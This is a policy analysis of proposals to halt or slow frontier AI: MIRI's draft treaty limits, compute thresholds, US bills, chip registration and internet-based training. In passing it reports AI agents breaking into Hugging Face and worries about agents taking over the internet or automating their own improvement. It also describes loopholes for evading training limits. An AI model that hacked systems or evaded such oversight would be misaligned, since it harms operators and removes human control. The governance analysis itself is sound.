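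Their draft agreement would therefore restrict research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It would also cover methods for spreading a large training run over many small sites, and the design of better AI chips. A technical body would decide which of this research governments must monitor and which they must ban. Governments could not fund, teach or publish banned research, or allow anyone else to do so. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would remain unrestricted.

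Inspectors from the United States and China would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations to check compliance. Larger permitted training runs could use only approved techniques, so an unfamiliar method in one of them would suggest that someone had been doing forbidden work. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because they estimate that the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred are critical. But they estimate that millions of people, perhaps tens of millions, have basic technical knowledge of AI, and they admit that a few researchers with ordinary computers could pursue a new approach unnoticed.

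Barnett adds that a lost limit would be very hard to restore. Governments can find hidden chips, at least in principle, but he calls continued algorithmic progress "almost impossible" to reverse. A later ban cannot make people forget a better method once it is widely known.

### The case against

Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", and that their restrictions would have to be somewhat broad within AI. The efficient methods that worry them also let a university train a model on a small budget, or a hospital adapt one to its own records. In the United States, a ban on publishing papers would also face a stronger free-speech objection than a ban on publishing weights, because people plainly write papers for others to read. The draft's main precedent is the law that makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone creates it, but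 courts have never clearly tested whether that law is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from describing how a hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court ruled.

The line between general and applied research is also hard to draw in advance. "Attention Is All You Need" presented the transformer mainly as a better way to translate text, so a rule that exempted work on particular applications could well have allowed it. Data raises the same problem. If Patel and Han are right that better data has contributed more than better model recipes, at least in small runs, then a large part of algorithmic progress consists of filtering web pages. A ban would have to cover a great deal of ordinary data work or miss much of that progress.

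The draft is also unclear about scaffolding. Its definition of methods for creating frontier models leaves out techniques, such as prompting, that don't change a model's weights. Yet its commentary says a ban would have to cover advances in inference as well as training. A programmer who wrote better agent software for a released model could not tell whether the work was legal. The technical body could settle such questions case by case, but that would give it wide power over what people may study.

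Opponents can also argue that the restrictions are unnecessary, since progress would slow anyway without large experiments. Gundlach and colleagues give this some support. If the benefits of the most valuable methods appear only at large scale, researchers confined to small runs would struggle to recognise them. Epoch AI's review quotes an OpenAI researcher who helped train GPT-4.5 as saying that many ideas look good in small tests but fail in large ones.

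*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations used in pretraining Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates how much computing it took to develop each one. About half would still have been possible if no developer had been allowed more than eight H100 chips. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) likewise argues that researchers could keep improving models even if the total supply of computing were frozen. But Barnett's count weights minor adjustments and major advances equally, so the half that needed little computing could account for much less than half of the improvement.

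A cap on computing would therefore probably slow progress a good deal without stopping it. Even at the 1.57-fold annual rate that Patel and Han measured in small runs, the compute needed for a given level of performance would fall about ninetyfold in ten years. The rate under a halt could be lower, because researchers would have far less money and computing than they had in the period measured. But the measured rate also leaves out any gains from post-training.

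The case for restricting research thus depends largely on how long a halt is meant to last. Barnett thinks that governments would probably need some restrictions for anything longer than a few months. That seems too strict if progress is threefold a year. Six months would then lower the compute needed by a factor of only 1.7, and governments could allow for this by setting the limit somewhat lower at the start. For a halt of several decades, which Scher and colleagues consider possible, a limit on computing probably could not hold without some control over research. Barnett warns that rules aimed at human researchers would be far less effective if AI systems could do the research themselves.

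## How halt proposals treat models already released

Most proposals to halt or slow AI development would let people keep running models they have already downloaded. The proposals differ mainly in how much further training of those models they would allow. A bill introduced in the US Congress in September 2026 appears to go beyond the rest, because it would ban possessing certain models.

### The limits in the MIRI draft

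MIRI's draft agreement of November 2025 has the most detailed rules. Scher and colleagues, who wrote it, would have preferred to limit what new models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they limited the computing used for training instead. Article IV bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training above 10^23 FLOP. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs need neither.

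The draft uses "post-training" more broadly than most researchers do, to mean any training of a model that existed before the agreement took effect. A developer therefore could not avoid the lower limit by training an old model on another trillion tokens of text and calling that pretraining. The same limit would apply to closed models.

Scher and colleagues set the lower limit because of models already in circulation. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had each taken more than 10^24 FLOP to train, and developers had published the weights of many of them. According to the draft's commentary, governments can't feasibly stop people from using these models, but it is "feasible to prevent large modifications to them". Without the lower limit, anyone with approval could train each of these models further with almost 10^24 FLOP.

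One of the draft's precedents is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which set limits on warships below what the naval powers already had and named the ships each country had to scrap. Scher and colleagues propose a similar limit but don't require anyone to scrap released models, so those models would keep an advantage over new ones. Training a new model could take at most a third of the computing that DeepSeek used to train V3, and its developer could use only approved techniques.

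| Size of one run | Rule in the draft | Share of DeepSeek-V3's training | Time on sixteen H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Approval and monitoring begin | 0.3% | 1 week |
| 10^23 FLOP | Ban on further training of an existing model | 3% | 10 weeks |
| 10^24 FLOP | Ban on all training | 33% | 2 years |

The times in the last column assume that each chip performs half of the 8-bit operations it is capable of, or about 10^15 a second. Scher and colleagues call this assumption realistic but optimistic. When DeepSeek trained V3, it got only about 3 × 10^14 operations per second from each chip, using about 3 × 10^24 FLOP over 2,788,000 chip-hours. At that rate, sixteen chips would take about eight months to reach the post-training limit.

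Limited memory would cause further delay with the largest models. A common training set-up needs about 16 bytes of memory per weight, so sixteen H100s, with 1,280 GB in total, have enough to retrain all of a model with about 80 billion weights. With a larger model, the group would have to train only a small part of it or keep moving data in and out of slower memory.

These times matter because sixteen H100s are the most anyone could keep outside a monitored facility. Scher and colleagues argue that this cap would make an illegally large training run infeasibly slow. That is reasonable for a run of 10^24 FLOP, which would take two years even on their optimistic assumption. It is much less convincing for the post-training limit, which a patient group could pass within a year on hardware it was allowed to own. The draft forbids using those chips for prohibited training, but their slowness would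 do little to enforce that rule.

To do a larger, permitted run, a developer would have to give the agreement's technical body supervised access to the training code and data. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be on site and approve the run in writing. The technical body could ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if its abilities looked worrying. It could also grant exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, including for runs above 10^24 FLOP.

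### DeepSeek-R1 as a test case

DeepSeek's post-training of V3-Base to make R1 is a useful test of the 10^23 limit because the company published the chip-hours. The total FLOP is the number of chip-hours times 3,600 seconds times the useful operations each chip performs per second. A reasonable starting point for that rate is 3 × 10^14, which DeepSeek achieved when training V3. Reinforcement learning is usually less efficient, since the chips spend much of their time writing out attempts one token at a time, so the table also shows the result at half that rate.

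| Stage | Chip-hours | FLOP at V3's rate | FLOP at half that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 5.5 × 10^22 |
| Creating fine-tuning data | 5,000 | 5 × 10^21 | 3 × 10^21 |
| R1 | 41,000 | 4.4 × 10^22 | 2.2 × 10^22 |
| Total | 147,000 | 1.6 × 10^23 | 7.9 × 10^22 |

The project as a whole was over the limit only if the chips averaged more than about 1.9 × 10^14 operations a second, or 63% of V3's rate. Scher and colleagues estimate R1's training at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP including the base model, compared with 3 × 10^24 for V3, which would leave as much as 10^24 for the post-training. Those figures are rounded, and the difference between them is probably much too large, since 147,000 chip-hours supply only about 5 × 10^23 FLOP even at the chips' full 16-bit speed.

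The answer also depends on what counts as one run. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero and R1 separately, each from V3-Base. If they count as separate runs, R1 was well under the limit and R1-Zero was slightly over it, assuming V3's rate. DeepSeek could have kept both runs legal by stopping R1-Zero about a tenth early, provided the inspectors approved them.

It is also unclear which operations count. In reinforcement learning, the model first generates attempts, which is inference, and only the later adjustment of its weights is training in the narrow sense. The draft defines a training run as the whole process that optimises a model's parameters and gives reinforcement learning as an example, so the attempts probably count. If they did not, R1 would be more clearly legal.

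A limit of 10^23 FLOP would therefore have come close to permitting the best-known improvement of an open base model. Cursor's further training for Composer 2.5 would have far exceeded it, by a factor of more than 150 if Moonshot used as much computing to train Kimi K2.5 as DeepSeek used for V3. At the computing rate per chip in V3's training, the 512 chips that Prime Intellect used for INTELLECT-3 would reach the limit in about eight days.

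### What a limit on each run misses

The limit is much looser for fine-tuning than for reinforcement learning on long tasks. Meta's Muse Spark Open uses 42 billion weights for each token, and training takes about six operations per weight used, so 10^23 FLOP would pay for

10^23 / (6 × 4.2 × 10^10) ≈ 4 × 10^11 tokens

That is 400 billion tokens, about ninety times the size of the example set DeepSeek assembled for R1, so a group with very good examples would run out of them long before it ran out of computing power.

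Reinforcement learning takes about eight operations per weight for each token, two to write the token and six to train on it, which reduces the allowance to about 300 billion tokens. The model could make 30 million attempts at mathematics problems if each attempt takes 10,000 tokens, but only 300,000 attempts at long software tasks if each takes a million. The limit would therefore most restrict training for long, independent work, the kind of training that advocates of a halt fear most.

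Of the ways to stay under the limit, distillation takes the least compute. DeepSeek's fine-tuning of a 32-billion-weight Qwen model on R1's solutions took around 2 × 10^21 FLOP, a fifth of the amount at which monitoring would begin. The draft would allow such projects without monitoring.

Someone could also pass the limit in small steps, by training a released model with just under 10^22 FLOP, saving the result and starting a new run from it. Ten such runs would add up to almost 10^23 FLOP, and none of them would need approval. In a year, sixteen chips could supply between 1.5 × 10^23 and 5 × 10^23 FLOP, depending on how efficiently their owner used them.

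Article V of the draft forbids owners to break up a cluster to get below the limit on unmonitored chips, or to rotate chips between sites to defeat monitoring. But Articles II and IV, which define and limit training, have no matching rule for adding up successive runs on the same weights. The definition of a training run does include "iterative self-play or curriculum training", so a government could argue that a planned series is a single run. It would have a weaker case against ten strangers who each downloaded the previous person's model, trained it a little more and published the result.

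A better rule would count all the training a model has received since the agreement began. A company could keep a record of this for its own models, but nobody keeps one for open models, and the training history can't be reliably determined from the weights. A cumulative limit would be easier to enforce against an organised project than against a series of hobbyists who each train the previous one's model further. That might be acceptable, since an organised project is more likely to make a large improvement.

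Better training methods would also let developers do more with 10^23 FLOP each year. Scher and colleagues would therefore let the head of the technical body lower a threshold immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both accepted it. The medium-sized runs that inspectors approved would also give the technical body some idea of what a given amount of computing could now achieve, but inspectors would learn nothing directly from runs too small to need approval.

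### A ban on possessing some models

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. The bill combines a temporary pause with permanent bans, and the bans would affect released models more than the pause would.

The pause would stop work on "advanced" systems, meaning those trained with 10^25 or more operations, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). It would begin immediately and last until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and had set clear rules. The threshold is ten times the one at which the MIRI draft would ban all training. R1 and gpt-oss-120b, at about 4 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP, both fall below it. If the law counted a base model's original training together with any later training, someone could put another 7 × 10^24 FLOP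 into DeepSeek-V3 before the pause applied, seventy times what the MIRI draft would allow. Composer 2.5 would exceed the threshold, at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP if the earlier assumption about Kimi K2.5 holds.

The permanent ban on superintelligence is harder to apply to open models. Sanders and Casar's early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence partly as a system that shows, or "can easily be modified to exhibit", abilities that match or exceed human ones across a broad range of tasks. Including possible modifications makes sense for an open-weight model, because its developer can't prevent them. But the summary doesn't define "easily", which could mean an afternoon on one chip or several months on a thousand.

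A test like that could also make a model illegal long after its release. Suppose researchers found an easy way to modify an old base model to make it much more capable. Everyone with a copy would then have a banned system, even though the weights had not changed. The definition in the introduced text, as Stan describes it, sounds narrower, because a system would have to beat human performance in most domains. An alternative test covers any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

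No released model comes close to either definition, so a ban on superintelligence alone would leave today's copies legal, but the ban on "superintelligence precursor characteristics" might outlaw some of them. Del Schlangen reports in Reason, a libertarian American magazine, that the bill lists six such traits and would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of them. The traits include the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and the capacity to get round restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving people, and modifying the system's own functions.

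The bill covers possession. GLM-5.3 has built working attacks on the Firefox browser, so it could well have the hacking trait, and if it does, anyone in the United States with the file on a private disk might be breaking the law. Penalties reach twenty years in prison in some cases, and Schlangen notes that they cover reckless as well as intentional violations. On this reading, the bill would try to remove some existing systems, which hardly any campaign for a halt asks for.

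Schlangen mainly objects that the bill would outlaw AI that the leading companies already make. He has good evidence, since the sponsors said in a press release that today's models can hack into computers and "automate research to build smarter AI". He also objects to banning a system for what it could do, before it has harmed anyone. This objection is weaker, because governments already restrict the possession of explosives and dangerous germs for what they could do. But those laws usually name the substance, while "the capacity to deceive humans" could describe nearly any chatbot.

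The sponsors probably don't intend such a broad ban. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and spoke enthusiastically about medical breakthroughs, according to Roll Call. In November he said he wanted a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI. A bill limited to that process could leave released models alone. But a court would apply the words Congress passed, so a narrower definition of the traits would give people who hold open models more protection than the sponsors' assurances do.

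If Congress passed the bill as introduced, it would mainly affect American hosting sites, cloud providers and businesses, as would the ban that MacCarthy favours. According to the summary by Sanders and Casar, the new department would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. It could not do either for copies abroad.

The pause has the same geographical limit, though the limit matters less for a pause if other countries follow. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Casar acknowledges that some people, including some in the industry, oppose a compulsory domestic pause without an international agreement. The bill would require the new department and the State Department to seek such an agreement, but President Trump told the United Nations that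 week that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind who support the bill, but considers it unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. The Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but declined to endorse the ban and called for "a more measured approach".

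### Testing before release

A year earlier, U.S. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced a less drastic bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938). It would set up a testing programme for advanced AI in the Department of Energy. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, developers would have to take part and hand over whatever the department asked for, including code, training data and weights. Those who failed to comply would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

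This would check new models but not those already released. It would be most useful if it counted publishing weights as deployment. Most people would understand the word that way, since publication gives everyone access to the system. The government could then examine a model while its developer still had the only copy. If the developer published first, the government could only fine the developer.

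The threshold limits how much the bill could do. Congress Docket describes an "advanced" system as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. That is ten times the threshold in the Sanders-Casar bill and about 33 times the computing used to train DeepSeek-V3. R1 and gpt-oss-120b would be exempt from testing, as would Composer 2.5 on the earlier assumption. The Secretary of Energy could propose another definition, but Congress would have to approve it, which could take longer than training a new model.

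Hawley's bill could still support a halt. MIRI's draft accepts the use of released models partly because Scher and colleagues do not expect models from mid-2025 to cause a catastrophe. If a company released a model that could cause one, governments would face the harder task Barnett describes, of monitoring how people use models. The bill's pre-release test might keep such a model out of circulation, but it would bind only developers within reach of American law, and the companies behind the strongest open-weight models are Chinese.

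### Slowing down the leading companies

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants the leading companies to slow down without stopping. He gives two reasons that arose during the year. AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He fears that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet. He argues that an extra year or two would let researchers use today's models to learn how to make stronger ones safe.

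His plan has three steps:

- outside evaluators work inside each leading company with access like an employee's;
- companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments;
- democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes principles for legislation, including compulsory testing and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, but calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei thinks that AI will bring great benefits, that companies can build it safely, and that authoritarian states must not build it first. His argument that a halt is infeasible therefore depends on other countries' future development and doesn't require that released weights have already made a halt impossible.

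None of his three steps would require anyone to withdraw a released model or stop training it. That makes his plan easier to carry out than the MIRI draft, but a slowdown would have a different effect on the gap between closed and open models. Suppose open models are *L* months behind, the leading companies slow to a fraction *s* of their old pace, and open developers keep improving at that old pace. Open models would then catch up after

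*L* / (1 − *s*) months

If open developers were four months behind and the leading developers cut their pace by half, the open developers would catch up in eight months. If the leaders cut their pace by only a quarter, it would take sixteen. It would probably take longer in practice, because open developers would have fewer new models to distil and might lack the chips to keep up their old pace. Amodei wants to keep export controls on chips for China, which would help preserve the lead during a slowdown.

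A slowdown that covered Chinese companies would avoid much of this difficulty, but he is cautious about whether governments could verify one. If it covered only American companies, the best available model might eventually have published weights, and evaluators at Anthropic or OpenAI would have no control over how people used it. This is a serious weakness in a plan meant to gain time for safety research.

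Sanders rejects a slowdown. When you are racing towards a cliff, he said, "you don't just ease up on the gas pedal". Casar objects to letting companies set voluntary commitments according to their own tolerance of risk, which he said no other industry does. His criticism applies more to the step Anthropic took alone in September than to the legislation Amodei proposed in November. Amodei would presumably answer that a slowdown governments will accept is better than a halt they won't, and the poor prospects of the Sanders-Casar bill lend that answer some support.

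### Stopping only the frontier

*Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* (danielms, 2026), a LessWrong post, makes the most direct case for leaving open models alone. The writer discloses working for a company that serves open-weight models, and so has a commercial interest in the conclusion. The post treats recursive self-improvement as the greatest danger and argues that the remedy is to stop frontier development, which requires no ban on open weights, data centres or AI in general.

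The argument relies on two factual claims. Current open models are not intelligent enough, and cannot work for long enough, to improve themselves without human direction. Companies behind the frontier could not use them for that purpose anyway, because AI research takes an enormous amount of computing. danielms also thinks that the leading companies' private models are far ahead in AI research and that the gap is probably growing. There is some evidence that it is growing. According to Reason, METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models had been improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, mostly because the company used AI in its own research.

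These points make a good case against banning today's open models as part of a halt. They are less helpful in deciding what "frontier" should mean once the leading companies have stopped. If the law named only those companies, others could catch up and publish their weights. To prevent this, the halt would have to restrict all training runs above a certain size, whoever did them, and put some limit on further training of released models. These rules would regulate open developers without banning open weights.

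danielms expects no company to regulate itself and recommends the Sanders-Casar bill as a way to pause advanced development. But if Schlangen reads the bill correctly, it could also ban possession of some open models that the post would leave alone. Someone who wants to stop only frontier development should prefer the bill's pause, or Casar's proposed "skinny" version, to the bill's list of forbidden traits.

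Harpaz wants to stop the production of AI chips. In *We need a hardware moratorium now*, he argues that the spread of open models defeats every other approach and that hardware is the only physical choke point in the supply chain. But stopping production would leave existing chips in place, so it would limit the growth of training without immediately preventing training.

Scher and colleagues considered a still stronger measure, decommissioning existing chips and the factories that make them. A country that broke the agreement might then need a decade or more to rebuild the hardware, which would give others much longer to respond. They instead proposed keeping the chips under monitoring, partly so that people could continue using existing AI models.

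## Whether limits on small-scale training can be enforced

A company would probably need tens of thousands of chips to build a model far beyond any existing one, and satellites can photograph the buildings that would hold them. Improving a released model can take a few hundred chips, and some useful changes need only one. Governments could find the large project quickly, but a project with a few hundred chips might look like any other server room. Whether a halt could limit further training of released models therefore depends on how many chips governments can track and how much people could do with the others.

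### Why frontier training is visible

One H100 draws 700 watts, which Scher and colleagues compare to the consumption of an average American home. Hundreds of thousands of them use as much electricity as a small city. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* compares the largest AI data centres with aluminium smelters. It put xAI's Colossus site in Memphis at 350 megawatts, with plans for 1.5 gigawatts, nearly as much as Bahrain's smelter uses. A site of that size needs large transmission lines and gives off a lot of heat, and satellites can detect both. Aaron Scher, the MIRI draft's first author, observed in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025) that companies also tend to announce such projects with pride.

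AI chips come from very few suppliers. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of a machine that TSMC needs. Scher guesses that about three factories produce all the main processors for AI chips. If he is right, inspectors could count new chips as they leave the factory.

These signs are weaker for smaller clusters. The 512 chips that DeepSeek used to make R1 would draw about 360 kilowatts, roughly a thousandth of what Colossus drew. Even a full pretraining run above the MIRI draft's limit no longer needs a conspicuous building. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced an open research project to train a model with 535 billion weights, of which it uses 23 billion for each token. Pretraining was due to finish on 1 December. The Chinese technology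 site Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026) reports that the run uses eleven Nvidia server racks for about three months and will take about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP. That is nearly three times the draft's limit on all training. At about 120 kilowatts each, the racks would draw 1.3 megawatts in total.

Marin works in the open, publishing its code and training logs as it goes. But it shows that governments could not rely on satellites and electricity bills to enforce a limit of 10^24 FLOP, and would need to know who had bought the chips.

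### Moving chips to monitored sites

The MIRI draft measures clusters in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. Anyone with chips totalling more than 16 H100-equivalents, in one place or linked to work together, would have to keep them in a declared facility that inspectors can enter. Large data centres could stay where they are, while owners of small clusters would move their chips to a monitored site and use them remotely, much as cloud customers do now.

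Each government would have 120 days to find and move these clusters and submit a register of them, with serial numbers where possible. It would then update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Owners would have to report what they have, and officials could compare those reports with several years of sales records, interview the people who build and maintain data centres, and follow up tips from whistleblowers. Governments might also buy chips from owners, including broken but repairable ones.

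An appendix to the draft allows much longer than 120 days for the smallest clusters. The table compares the appendix's schedule with the time each size of cluster would need to reach the draft's 10^23 FLOP limit on further training of an existing model, using the draft's optimistic assumption about speed.

| Cluster, in H100-equivalents | How easy to find, according to the draft | Target for registration | Time to reach 10^23 FLOP |
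|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | Day 1 | 3 hours |
| 1,000 | Unclear | Day 10 | 28 hours |
| 100 | Possibly quite difficult | Day 100 | 12 days |
| 16 | Likely to be challenging | Year 2 | 10 weeks |

The schedule suits a halt on pretraining, because officials would first visit the few largest sites, which contain most of the world's AI chips. It is much less suited to limiting changes to released models. A cluster of nearly a hundred chips could pass the post-training limit in under two weeks, but it could stay unregistered for up to two years. The training would be illegal from the first day, but nobody would be able to check for it for a long time.

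Scher admits that international verification of small data centres looks hard. His main reason for hope is that the owners are mostly companies, which usually obey the law and employ people who might report violations. He worries more about governments. The United States and China might each hold back some chips for a secret project because each suspects the other of doing so.

### Telling training from ordinary use

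Inspectors at a monitored site would still have to make sure that chips meant to answer users' questions aren't training a model. The draft's main technical idea is to keep the connections between groups of chips slow. In a large training run, these groups constantly exchange updates to the model's weights, whereas groups answering separate questions need to exchange little data. Slow connections would therefore allow inference but make large-scale training impractical.

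Inspectors could also install cameras, measure power use, and rerun a sample of an operator's declared work to check that the results match. If they still could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch the chips off. Scher called this research early-stage in 2025, and was unsure whether limits on connections would keep working as methods for distributed training improved. Chips that securely report their own workloads would make monitoring easier, but the draft cites an estimate that they would take two to five years to develop.

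Reinforcement learning is harder than pretraining to distinguish from ordinary use because so much of it is inference. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) cites Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2, in which the machines generating the model's outputs used four times as much computing as the machines updating its weights. To detect such training, inspectors would need to know where a model's outputs go, as well as how much data passes between the chips.

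### How many chips might stay outside

Epoch AI estimated at the end of 2025 that the world had about 15.7 million H100-equivalents of AI computing power. If governments monitored 99% of that, the remaining 157,000 would have about half the computing power of one of the largest data centres. They would be far less useful than half a data centre if they were scattered among thousands of owners with no plan to work together. But Scher and colleagues are right that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, which can be large even when a high percentage is monitored.

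Some of the remaining chips are already on the black market. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Their draft nevertheless asks governments only to make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales of loose chips, and does not require them to register every chip. They expect few loose chips to be unaccounted for once officials have catalogued the clusters. Their smuggling estimate makes that seem optimistic, although many of the smuggled chips are presumably in clusters large enough for officials to catalogue.

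Consumer graphics cards are a separate problem because they are so common. Scher says that his team did not mean to cover gaming hardware, and few people own enough of it to reach the limit. But cards in different homes can train a model together. The company Pluralis trained a model with 7.5 billion weights over the internet on more than 1,700 consumer-grade cards. The draft's definition of a cluster includes chips that are "networked to perform workloads together", so a large enough network would be illegal outside a declared facility. Officials would have little reason to suspect any one home, so they would have to find the organisers.

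### Training over the internet

Distributed training spreads one run over several places. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large companies that link their own data centres from communities that pool computers over the internet. Governments could still see each of the companies' data centres, but a community network has no central building to inspect and no single operator who can shut it down.

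The largest training runs conducted over the internet are still small next to those of the leading companies. The table compares three of them with Marin, which uses a conventional cluster.

| Project | Weights | Training computing | Share of the draft's 10^24 limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, 2024 | 10 billion | 6 × 10^22 FLOP | 6% |
| Covenant-72B, 2026 | 72 billion | 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP | 48% |
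| Orion-100B, 2026 | 100 billion | 7 × 10^20 FLOP | 0.07% |
| Marin, 2026 (conventional) | 535 billion | 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP | 270% |

Covenant-72B is the most impressive of the models trained over the internet. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues report in *Covenant-72B* (2026) that about 17 participants were contributing at any time, and that their chips spent 94.5% of the time computing instead of waiting for one another. The figure for INTELLECT-1, a much smaller model, was about 82%. On a broad test of school and university subjects, Covenant-72B scored 67.1%, against 65.6% for a Llama 2 model of similar size that Meta released in 2023. According to the newsletter *ImportAI 449* (2026), users would have been pleased with Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024, but it was a bit old-fashioned for 2026.

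The project was also easy to see, because anyone could join and a public blockchain recorded at least 70 participants. Each participant needed at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, together equivalent to about 18 H100s. All of them would therefore have been above the MIRI draft's threshold and had to move to a monitored site.

Orion-100B set a record for model size but not for the amount of training. Cruz's *Orion-100B* describes a two-day demonstration by Macrocosmos, the system's developer. The demonstration used 48 older chips in five American data centres and ran about 65% as fast as the same chips would have in one place. Macrocosmos stopped it after 1.1 billion tokens because of the cost. That is a tiny fraction of the tokens a useful model of that size needs. At the same pace, the network would have taken about ten months to reach 10^23 FLOP.

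Spreading a training run over more sites also makes each operation less useful. According to Epoch AI, going from one site to eight worsens the finished model about as much as dividing the training computing by 1.5. By simple extrapolation, a network of 10,000 sites would need six times as much computing as a single cluster to produce an equally good model.

Epoch AI found that training runs conducted over the internet had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs, though frontier runs were still about a thousand times larger. It expects decentralised developers to remain behind for the rest of the decade, mainly because they will struggle to get enough chips. But a run could exceed a fixed legal limit without coming close to the frontier. Covenant-72B's training compute was already almost half of the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP for new models, and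 nearly five times its limit for further training of existing ones.

A halt would remove much of what made that growth possible, because today's projects recruit in public, publish their methods and rent chips freely. Robi Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, concludes that the draft's 16-chip threshold would by itself leave a gap in enforcement, but that chip registers, memory limits, whistleblower programmes and inspections could together make distributed training possible to monitor again. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) gives a more doubtful assessment of the long run, warning that governments' ability to detect frontier training by physical means "could erode within a decade".

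The most relevant example of training a released model over the internet is INTELLECT-2. Prime Intellect started from QwQ-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and used more than 800 machines to improve it by reinforcement learning. People can therefore already do this kind of post-training without a large data centre. But Prime Intellect went back to a single cluster for INTELLECT-3, a larger project. This suggests that people still settle for internet training when they lack a better option, and a halt would put them in that position.

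### Whether one missed group is enough

Critics of a halt often argue that enforcement has to be perfect. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which produced the draft, accepts the reasoning behind this. It writes that a single reckless project could undo everyone else's caution if it reached a capability that threatens human survival, and that a halt that doesn't cover the whole world cannot completely remove the risk.

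Some groups would almost certainly escape notice. If a hidden project had a 5% chance of being discovered each month, it would have a 54% chance of lasting one year and a 29% chance of lasting two. Investigators would have only about a 3% chance of finding all of ten such projects within two years. Nobody knows the real monthly rate, but it would have to be very high for enforcement to catch everyone.

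The reply is that a halt only has to keep hidden projects too small and slow to reach the dangerous capability. Suppose again that superintelligence would take 10^27 FLOP with today's methods, which is only a guess. A group with 1,000 hidden H100s would need about 32 years, even at the draft's optimistic speed, and would have to pay its staff, replace worn-out chips and stay secret throughout. A group with 100,000 chips would need less than four months, but satellites could see its power supply.

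This reply holds only while training methods stay about the same. If they became three times as efficient each year, a group that started after three years of this would need only about 14 months with the same 1,000 chips. At the slower rate that Patel and Han measured in small pretraining runs, the same group would need about eight years. Limits on chips alone would therefore work for some years but not for decades.

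Released models complicate enforcement because one group's gain can spread to everyone. A hidden team that made an open model better at AI research could publish the new weights, and the next team could start from there. Several small projects might together achieve what none of them could alone. A noticeably better model would also prove to investigators that somebody had broken the rules, and they could look for the group, though they could not take back the published weights.

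How much it matters if enforcers miss a group also depends on the purpose of the halt. One team that fine-tunes a model to break into computers would defeat a halt meant to prevent every gain in capability, but if the aim is to prevent superintelligence, that team is only a matter for ordinary law enforcement. The MIRI draft's limit on post-training falls between these cases, since a few violations would weaken it without making the agreement pointless.

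### Countries that do not join

A country outside the agreement could download the same released models and train them openly. The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues this would be manageable if the coalition included the countries that make and own most of the chips. Members would stop selling chips and chip-making equipment to outsiders, and would check that nobody abroad was using their data centres for forbidden training. Outsiders' existing chips would wear out and become outdated, and they would find it extremely hard to make replacements.

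The proposal also includes rewards and penalties. Members would get access to the coalition's computing power for approved uses, and poorer countries would get help paying for monitoring. Countries that stayed out could face sanctions and bans on selling their AI services to members. Member countries would bar their citizens from helping with forbidden research anywhere, and the coalition would fund safer research by former AI developers to make it harder for other countries to hire them. As a last resort, members could disable or destroy the hardware of a country that seemed to be building superintelligence.

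There is a fairly strong argument that such a coalition could work without every country, but it would need certain members. Based on figures in Epoch AI's reports, about 18% of recent AI computing power went to countries other than the United States and China. Applied to a world total of 15.7 million H100-equivalents, that share would be nearly three million, far more than any private group could hide. Many of those chips are probably in countries that depend on American or Chinese trade, which gives the coalition a way to persuade them. It would be much harder to do without China, which is developing its own chip industry and whose companies release the strongest open-weight models.

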